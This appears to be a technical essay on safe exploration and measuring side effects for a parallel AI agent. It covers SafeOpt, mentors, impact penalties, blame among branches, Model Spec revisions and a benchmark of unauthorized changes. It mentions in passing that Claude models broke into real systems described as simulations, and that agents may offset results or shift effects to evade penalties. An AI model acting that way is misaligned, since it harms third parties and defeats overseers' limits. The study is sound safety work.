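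SafeOpt assumes that trying one option doesn't change the results of the others, so it doesn't need a way back. A rover needs to avoid dangerous ground and also keep a safe route back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines these two requirements in one method and tests it on Martian terrain. A rover that avoided dangerous ground but ignored the return journey soon reached a place with no safe path onward. The combined method explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

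### Four branches that share one address

Suppose the firm must keep complaints to at most 0.30% of its emails, because mail providers penalize senders that recipients often report as spam. It has been writing to shops from one address at 50 emails a day, and its records show a complaint rate of at most 0.15%. Higher volumes mean writing to shops with less interest in the product, so the firm assumes that each extra daily email raises the rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. At *n* emails a day, the rate is then at most

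0.15 + 0.001 × (*n* − 50) percent.

This reaches 0.30% when *n* is 200, so the firm knows that it can send up to 200 emails a day.

Now suppose the agent opens four branches, one for each region of the country, and gives each the rule "send no more than 200 emails a day". All four obey the rule, but together they send 800 emails a day from the same address, and the bound on the complaint rate rises to 0.90%. If the true rate is that high, the firm will receive about seven complaints a day, while the limit for 800 emails is 2.4. The true rate may be much lower, and the mailing may turn out to be harmless, but the firm has no grounds for believing so.

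The rule measures the wrong quantity. The complaint rate depends on the total number of emails sent from the address, so the agent must test that total against the safe set. The firm could give each branch 50 emails, or let all four draw on a shared allowance of 200. The shared allowance is more flexible, but each branch has to reserve its emails before sending them. Otherwise all four could read the balance as 200 at the same moment and each send 200 emails.

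The firm can reach 800 emails a day only in stages. If it sends 200 a day and measures a complaint rate of at most 0.20%, the rate has room to rise by 0.10 points, which extends the limit by 100 emails. If every later stage also gives 0.20%, the firm needs six rounds of results to move from 200 to 800. It can't run the six stages at once, because each depends on the results of the one before. A safe set grows only through feedback, and no feedback arrives while a batch is going out, so the whole batch must be safe given what the firm knew when it started.

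One complaint among 200 emails is already a rate of 0.50%, so a single day's count is almost useless. To be 95% confident at each stage that the rate is no higher than 0.20%, the firm needs about 1,500 emails without a complaint, which takes eight days at 200 a day. With one or two complaints, it needs more emails. If six tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false assurance is about 26%. SafeOpt avoids this by using margins wide enough for its confidence level to cover all rounds together.

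The 0.001 is the weakest number in the calculation because the firm can't learn it from records that cover only 50 emails a day. If the true figure is 0.002, the rate at 200 emails could be as high as 0.45%, and the safe limit was only 125. The firm should therefore choose a pessimistic figure. Complaints can also damage an address's reputation for later mailings, although SafeOpt assumes that they don't.

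### Asking a supervisor

SafeOpt is little help when the agent meets something unlike anything it has tried. For example, a shopkeeper might reply to an enquiry by asking for exclusive rights to sell the product. Nothing the agent has learned about sending more emails helps it answer, but the firm's owner may know what to do.

Plaut and colleagues study when an agent should ask for help. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what the mentor would do. They define an action's payoff as the chance that it causes no catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs across all steps is the chance of finishing the whole run without a catastrophe. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in practice one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

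Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's. The aim is to bring total regret to zero, not just the average per step, because tiny risks add up over many steps, as they do over 200 emails. The agent should also become self-sufficient, with the share of steps on which it asks for help approaching zero.

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if it can apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: an action the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe as what the mentor would do now, and the loss of safety is at most proportional to the difference between the situations.

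They first prove that this is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides all possible situations into many small sections and lets the correct action differ unpredictably between them. The agent asks too seldom to learn about most sections, so it guesses in them and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries a tiny risk, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, *L* equal to 1 and too few questions to make a difference, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 270,000.

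The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and an ordinary learning algorithm must be able to learn that class if errors are harmless. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the total regret and the share of the time the agent asks the mentor approach zero. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks at random now and then, and it always asks when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

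The number of questions can still be large. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10. The theorem is therefore little help to a firm with 200 emails to send, though asking about unfamiliar cases is still sensible.

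This first result covers only avoiding catastrophe, so an agent that does nothing useful could satisfy it if its mentor did nothing either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment with irreversible changes and no resets. Regret and the number of questions again grow more slowly than the number of steps.

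Local generalization is the doubtful assumption for the firm. An email that offers the product at £2.40 could be ruinous, even though it differs from a safe one offering it at £24.00 only in the position of the decimal point. The agent has to measure similarity by what matters, such as the price, the promises and the recipient, and it may not know what matters. The guarantee also makes the agent only about as careful as its mentor, so if the owner is willing to waste shopkeepers' time, the agent will learn to do the same.

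Running branches in parallel weakens the method in another way. The agent normally asks less over time because each answer covers similar later cases. But if 200 branches meet the same unfamiliar situation at once, either all 200 ask the owner or all 200 guess. It is better for one branch to ask while the rest wait for the answer. The agent should also tell the owner the scale of the plan, since an owner who approves one email hasn't necessarily approved 200.

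### Agents that try everything

All these methods give something up. The Mars rover leaves some craters unexplored, SafeOpt may miss the best price, and an agent with a mentor aims only to match the mentor. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that no agent can meet a strong version of the goal of exploring carefully and still finding the best course of action in the end.

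Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as the trap allows. They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer bring about its destruction.

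The proof relies on the fact that an agent can never rule out an extremely good outcome from an action it has stopped trying. If it tries something dangerous ten times and then stops for good, there is still a possible environment that fits everything it has seen but in which the eleventh attempt has that outcome. An agent that must do well in *every* environment can't ignore this one, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all falls toward zero. An agent that stops trying has to accept that it might be missing something wonderful, as one of the three researchers did when he wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would make him fly, but never tested it.

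The theorem gives no timetable and has no direct bearing on a search that ends after 200 emails. One can also reject its requirement that an agent do well in every conceivable world, since no firm needs that. An agent that weighs the odds can reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always yields a reward of ½, while a risky one yields nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, the risky action is worth trying once. After a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever yield a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than the safe ½.

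The theorem is best read as a warning about instructions like "Keep going until you have found the best possible approach", which commit an agent to trying things that a sensible person would leave untried. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety, like that of Plaut and colleagues' agent, depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster.

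### What developers tell their models about asking first

Developers of AI models have to give similar advice in words. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). But OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also describes a need for agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An agent that asked about every detail would be useless. A model that follows the Spec therefore has to judge which details to ask about, without a numerical test like the one in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm.

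OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found several changes that bear on exploration:

- A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.
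- It should check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection.
- It should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.
- The principle "Control and communicate side effects" moved from the "root" level, which OpenAI alone sets, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it.

The first change addresses incidents like those in which Claude models broke into real systems that their instructions had described as a simulation. The delegation rule fits the four branches well, since an agent limited to 200 emails shouldn't send 800 by handing the work to four helpers.

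The last change is harder to defend. Mowshowitz regrets it, though he reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. But most of the side effects fall on people other than the user. The firm's owner can reasonably waive a warning about the firm's own files, but has no standing to waive the interests of 200 shopkeepers. OpenAI's separate principle of minimizing harm may still protect the shopkeepers from serious injury, but a wasted two minutes may not count as harm.

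The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 instead mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Compliance with a rule is easier to check afterwards, but an explanation may work better in situations the rules don't cover, and untried actions produce many of these. Neither rules nor explanations help a branch that has no information about how many emails the other branches are sending.

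Written guidance is also weak evidence of how models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Li found that the strongest models duplicated more actions when they could check for themselves, which suggests where behaviour may depart from the guidance. A model may ask when it can tell that it doesn't know something, but this doesn't help when it is wrongly confident.

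The firm should therefore not rely on the model alone to decide when to ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set rules for what the agents may do alone, with a separate check before the agents act. Such a check is the natural place to enforce the firm's shared limit of 200 emails. It can count the emails from all four branches and block the 201st, even when the branch that wrote it would not have asked.

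## Measuring the combined side effects of all branches

A shared check that counts emails can block the 201st, but it doesn't cover the prices the firm's branches show or the components they order. To judge the whole search, the firm needs to add up all the branches' effects on other people. Researchers have tried to calculate such totals with *impact measures*, formulas that score how far an agent's actions have moved the world from a *baseline*, the state chosen for comparison. They developed the main formulas between 2015 and 2021, mostly for one agent in a small simulated world. The firm can't compute these formulas, but their flaws are relevant to any simpler count it might use.

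### The general formula

The designer of an agent can usually say what it should do, but can't list everything it should leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore propose a general penalty for changing the world. The agent maximizes

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* is its impact and *μ* is the weight given to impact. They cap *u* but not *R*, so that no amount of success can make up for an unlimited impact. Without the penalty, an agent whose only goal is to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet.

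Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply a penalty at every step. The agent's total reward at step *t* is

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, *d* is the distance between these two states, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The designer must choose both a baseline and a way to measure distance, and either choice can give the agent bad incentives.

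### Three baselines

| Baseline | The world it describes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the result its user wanted |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent has no reason to prevent delayed harm it has already set in motion |

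Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms in which the agent moves one square at a time. In one room, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi toward a customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the plate. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents that used the two more refined distance measures took the plate off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, but left it alone with either of the other baselines. If the firm used the starting state as its baseline, it would blame its agent for every component the supplier sold to anyone during the search.

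In another room, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. This behavior is called *offsetting*. The firm's agent might similarly find a shop that wants the product, report its success and then talk the shop out of buying it, because the shop would never have heard of the product without the agent.

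The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes each action only once, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Even a penalty that accounts for future effects counts the vase against the agent only when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

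In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that a good baseline would let an agent undo the steps it took toward its goal but not the results of reaching it. By this standard, the firm's agent should cancel surplus orders but shouldn't discourage an interested shop. They found no existing baseline that made this distinction. They also point out that inaction can be dangerous, such as when an agent is driving on a highway. If the firm has asked a supplier to hold parts until Friday, an agent that does nothing leaves the supplier waiting.

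### Three ways to measure distance

The simplest way to measure distance is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. This treats all irreversible actions alike, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, instead asks how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

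reach(*x*; *y*) = the largest possible expected value of *γ*ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If *γ* is 1, reachability is simply the best chance of ever getting to *y*. The distance from the baseline is then

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(reach(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − reach(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

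The sum runs over all possible states *s*, and |*S*| is their number. The agent is penalized for every state that is harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and states that are easier to reach don't reduce the penalty. In a third gridworld, the agent could push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. Agents with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

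*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*k*) Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *k* is the number of extra goals the designer uses to measure side effects, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could expect to do on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so the formula uses the stepwise baseline. Because the formula takes absolute differences, it also penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve the extra goals, which discourages the agent from gathering power.

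The *future-tasks* method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, rewards the agent for leaving the world fit for whatever it may have to do next. The extra reward is

*β* · *D*(*s*) · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · E[*γ*ᵐ],

where *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be to reach goal *i*, and E means the expected value. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* otherwise. The number *m* is how many steps it takes to reach goal *i* from the actual state *s* or from the baseline state *s*′, whichever takes longer. Suppose a goal is five steps away from the baseline and *γ* is 0.9. The agent gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59, even if it has brought the goal closer. If it has pushed the goal eight steps away, it gets 0.43. Without the baseline, the method would reward the agent for stopping the customer from eating the sushi, because some future task might involve sushi.

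### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can leave boxes permanently stuck. In a puzzle with two boxes, agents with no penalty caused two side effects per run, as did agents rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable. The exact future-tasks method caused none, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled both puzzles but caused an average of 0.53 side effects per run with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

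Turner and colleagues next ran a much larger test, using the game suite introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Its worlds contain patterns of coloured cells that grow or die according to their neighbours, so a single action can set off a chain of changes. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and its task reward did not depend on the green cells. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. They used only one extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration without any information about the task.

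| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough to prevent so much damage. Turner and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They also tried penalizing every difference from the starting state, which prevented more damage than their own method in two of the three tasks where little changed without the agent. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

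These agents needed millions of practice steps, and the penalty did not stop them from making serious mistakes during training. Such mistakes don't matter in a game, but the firm's agent would be practising with real shopkeepers, whom its mistakes could harm.

### Choosing what to count and how much it weighs

Relative reachability can also put almost no penalty on later actions when an agent takes many similar ones. Suppose a state is a list of which of the 200 shops have read an email from the firm. With *γ* equal to 1, the first email puts half of all states out of reach, because no shop can un-read it, and the distance from the baseline is 0.5. After ten emails the distance is 1 − ½¹⁰, or 0.999. The remaining 190 emails together add less than 0.001, so an agent that has sent ten has almost no reason to hold back the rest. Giving some states more weight than others, which Krakovna and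 colleagues suggest for future work, might correct this, but the exact method would still compare every pair of states, and even this simple description has 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world using millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, instead of comparing every detail. The agent's impact is the largest change it makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. This measure might detect an agent that was taking over the world, but annoying 200 shopkeepers would not noticeably change Shanghai's share prices, so the firm has to add the shopkeepers' time to the list of facts itself.

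A list of facts also needs some view of which ones matter. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review an example in which an AI's actions put the Earth slightly off balance and so significantly change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. A measure based on displaced mass would treat killing every human as trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The agent might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. They also object that such penalties discourage welcome surprises, such as a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

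The penalty's weight is also hard to set. A cautious designer might start with a high weight, under which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe range in between, so one small reduction could turn a useless agent into a dangerous one. In the 2018 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best result on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. This is a fair way to compare formulas, but a firm that had such a score wouldn't need an impact measure.

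### Twelve orders from a stock of ten

Parallel branches add a problem that a better distance formula can't solve. Suppose the firm's 12 trial orders, one unit per branch, all go to the same seller, which has ten units in stock. Other customers would otherwise have bought all ten.

Together, the 12 orders deprive other customers of 10 units, the seller's entire stock. Adding up the effects of individual branches can give a different total. If we remove one branch's order and keep the other 11, those orders still empty the shelf, so that branch's effect is 0. The same is true of every branch, so the total is 0. If we instead treat each branch as acting alone, each takes one unit and the total is 12, which is more than the seller had.

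Neither error is safe. Suppose the seller also raises its price by £2 whenever fewer than five units are left. One order alone leaves nine, so it doesn't trigger the rise. If the other 11 branches order anyway, the price goes up whether or not the twelfth does.

| Method | Units lost to other customers | Price rise for later customers |
|---|---|---|
| Each branch with the others acting, added up | 0 | £0 |
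| Each branch alone, added up | 12 | £0 |
| All branches against a world in which none acts | 10 | £2 |

Both ways of measuring branch by branch miss the price rise, so averaging them would miss it too. The baseline must therefore be a world in which no branch acts. For the firm, this is the world in which the owner never started the search, without any of the agent's branches or the helpers they create.

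*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) makes a related distinction between what one agent could have improved by acting differently and what a group could have improved together. The shelf still empties if one or two branches hold back, but if three do, one unit is left for someone else. A check on fewer than three branches at a time would therefore miss the problem.

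The combined effect is easier to measure when the orders go out one after another. The firm can compare the stock before and after each order. The first ten orders take one unit each and the last two take none, which gives the correct total of ten. But these comparisons are a poor way to assign responsibility, because the sixth order appears to cause the whole price rise. When the orders go out in a batch, every branch observes the same ten units in stock and has no information about its place in the queue.

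*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that do no harm alone but cause side effects together, as when several carry large shelves down a narrow corridor and block it for human workers. A central monitor computes a penalty for the robots' joint behaviour, then divides it among them according to how much each could have reduced it. For the 12 identical orders, this method would split the total penalty of ten units equally, so each branch would receive about 0.83.

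They tested the method with two real robots on a delivery task, on a map that made some side effects unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects spent 40.3% of the time in harmful states. Judging each robot by the difference it could make with the other held fixed only reduced this to 38.9%, while dividing the joint penalty reduced it to 10.3%. The test was small, and the monitor was built with knowledge of which states were harmful, which the firm would have to find out. But it would make sense for the firm too to measure the joint effect before dividing the blame, if it divides it at all.

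### Harms that no single act makes noticeable

Derek Parfit discusses the same puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed the victim. Neither person individually made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

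Parfit extends this to effects too small to notice. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current through a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause severe pain. The firm's agents could do something similar, though much milder, to a supplier's website by sending 1,000 requests at once. If each request delayed other visitors by an unnoticeable two milliseconds, together they would cause a two-second delay that everybody would notice.

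Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that ordinary reasoning about consequences can handle such cases. Kagan argues that if a thousand small steps lead from no pain to severe pain, at least one of them must make a noticeable difference. People who don't know which step that is should consider the chance that it is theirs. If the two-second delay drives away ten customers, each request drives away 0.01 customers on average, which may be reason enough not to send it. Julia Nefsky objected that the steps can lead to severe pain without any one of them making a noticeable difference, because "noticeable" has no sharp boundary.

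Kagan's reply depends on uncertainty, which the stock example lacks. If the other 11 branches are certain to order, a branch's own order makes no difference, so its expected harm is exactly zero. Parfit's principle is needed if each order is a separate decision. But the firm doesn't have to settle the dispute, because its owner makes one decision that starts all 12 orders. On either view, that decision causes the loss of ten units.

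Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use effects that appear only in combination. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each judges its own impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each AI counts as having low impact even though together they save the planet.

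The same reasoning could hide a joint harm. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch, not a general solution. If it means each AI judges its own impact as if it were acting alone, as Alice and Bob do, the patch would still miss the seller's £2 price rise.

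### Effects on other people's goals

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can still do. After the firm's agent buys all ten units, it has more options than before, but ten other customers have fewer. A measure that counted only the agent's lost options could miss the harm to those customers.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure what others can still do. In the basic version, the agent receives its usual reward, *r*₁, multiplied by a weight *α*₁. When it finishes, it also receives

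*γα*₂ Σ *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s*′).

Here *s*′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, not a baseline. Each *V* is a guess about how well others can do from that state, *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right, and *γ* discounts the future. The weight *α*₂ is a "caring coefficient", and when it is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory that needed a key, and there was only one key. Rewards were negative because every step subtracted a point.

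| Weight on the other agent (*α*₂) | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses one point and saves the second agent 90, so even a caring coefficient of 1/90 is enough to justify returning it. Coefficients above 1 only shift the loss from one agent to the other. A firm that gave even a small weight to its suppliers' other customers would at least return parts it didn't need.

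Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose versions that measure the effect on the worst-off person or count only losses. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. Under the basic version, it leaves the doll near most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it chooses the place where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the version that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of them. This last version is the closest to what the firm needs, since the shopkeepers haven't asked the firm to make them better off.

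The method requires a good guess about what other people want and a way to compare one person's losses with another's, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. They also note that an agent might avoid finishing its task to delay the penalty. Taking other people into account also doesn't guarantee that the agents' combined side effects are counted correctly. When Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the method for their two robots, the robots spent 46.8% of the time in harmful states, more than robots that ignored side effects.

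### Counting unauthorized changes by language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly checks whether the agent had permission, instead of using a baseline. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a coding agent that completes an innocent task but does damage on the way, such as deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a similar failure in office work. It gave 11 models 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, and listed in advance which changes each task permitted. A program then replayed the agent's log and marked every other change, except routine bookkeeping, as "collateral damage".

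Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those cases people outside the organization could see the result. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of their tasks. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that models can be similarly good at finishing tasks but differ in how often they exceed the tasks' limits.

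That gap is smaller than it first appears. Among runs that reached their goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, but this falls to 4.1% when 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks are excluded. One such task was a request to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The right response was to ask for clarification, so these tasks had no goal to check and every run counted as a success. They account for about three-quarters of the successful runs with unauthorized changes.

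Telling three of the models to seek confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Checking permissions takes far less computation than working out how every action affects every possible future, and anyone can repeat the check from the log. But it can't measure the combined effect of permitted actions. If the owner has approved all 12 component orders, each scores zero for collateral damage, and so does the whole batch, even though it empties the shelf. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states explicitly that it measures compliance, not harm. The firm also needs a record of the harm its authorized actions caused other people.

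### A shared ledger

A ledger shared by all branches, listing a few quantities that the firm can count or estimate, is a usable substitute for an impact measure. The example below assumes that an email takes two minutes to read, that each component order costs £400 and takes the seller five minutes to process, and that 30 visitors pay £30 for a product when the firm would otherwise have charged them £24.

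| | Messages | Minutes of other people's time | Money | Stock taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 enquiry emails | 200 | 400 | None | None |
| Five prices shown to 10,000 visitors | 0 | 0 | £180 extra paid | None |
| 12 component orders | 12 | 60 | £4,800 committed | 10 units |
| **All branches** | **212** | **460** | **£180 extra paid, £4,800 committed** | **10 units** |

Every total is measured against what would have happened if the firm had never started the search. The stock entry is therefore ten units, not the sum of the effects each of the 12 branches reports. To find this figure, the firm has to check the seller's stock before and after the batch and allow for what others bought in the meantime. Each branch should enter its expected effects before it acts, so that the other branches can see them, and correct the entry afterwards.

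The ledger should leave out the results the firm wanted. A shop's decision to stock the product isn't a side effect, and counting it as one could give the agent a reason to talk the shop out of it. Cancelling a surplus order should reduce the stock total if the seller can still sell the unit to someone else. But minutes already spent should stay in the total, and a correction adds more, even if it is welcome.

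Totals can hide a heavy burden on one person, since 400 minutes could mean two minutes each for 200 shopkeepers or most of a working day for one. Naiff and Goel suggest that when people disagree about how large an impact is, a cautious agent should use the highest rating. The firm can follow a similar rule by recording the most time its branches have taken, in total, from any one person. This would show, for example, that four regional branches had all written to the same chain's head office.

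If the columns stay separate, the firm can set a limit for each one and doesn't have to decide how many minutes of a stranger's time are worth one component. But an agent that is good at staying within the limits may shift its effects to something the ledger doesn't count. If the firm counted only messages, the agent could send fewer but longer ones. The column for minutes would show that, but no column would record a shopkeeper's false belief about the price. The ledger therefore needs a space for other effects, and a person should read what the branches write there.

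The firm can get the number of messages and the money committed from the agent's log, much as *Task Success Is Not Enough* drew its evidence from the log. The minutes of other people's time have to be estimated, because nobody times how long a stranger spends on an email. The firm should set that estimate itself, on the high side, and apply it to every branch. If the agent set the estimate, it could improve its record by assuming that shopkeepers read faster.

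## Choosing how many branches to run at once

The ledger records the burden a search puts on other people, but the agent could reach the same 200 shops in one batch or in ten. Testing in parallel takes less time but more actions than testing sequentially. The firm gets most of the benefit of the time saved, while shopkeepers and suppliers bear most of the extra actions.

### Searching one option at a time

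In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order for a purely sequential search. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. For each box, she knows the odds of the possible rewards and the cost of opening it. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found.

Each box has a *reservation price*, the guaranteed reward that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If results arrive at once, the reservation price *z* of a box satisfies

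*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)],

where *c* is the cost of opening the box, *x* is the reward inside and E means the expected value. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. If a box holds a reward *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

The rule sometimes favours an option with a lower expected gain. Suppose the firm wants one shop to launch its product and each approach costs £10. A local shop has a 50% chance of agreeing, and a launch there is worth £200. A national chain has only a 5% chance of agreeing, but a launch there is worth £1,500. The local shop offers the higher expected gain, £90 against £65, but its reservation price is £180 and the chain's is £1,300, so the agent should try the chain first. If it started with the local shop, it would go on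 to approach the chain whatever the answer, so it would always pay for both approaches. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example in the same way.

The rule needs to be applied carefully when failures have side effects. Outcomes worse than the reservation price don't affect that price, however bad they are, because Pandora can ignore a poor reward. The rule therefore treats a chain that politely declines the same as one that takes offence and warns other retailers. Weitzman's advice to try risky options with high payoffs early is sound for testing designs on a computer but less sound for emailing retailers.

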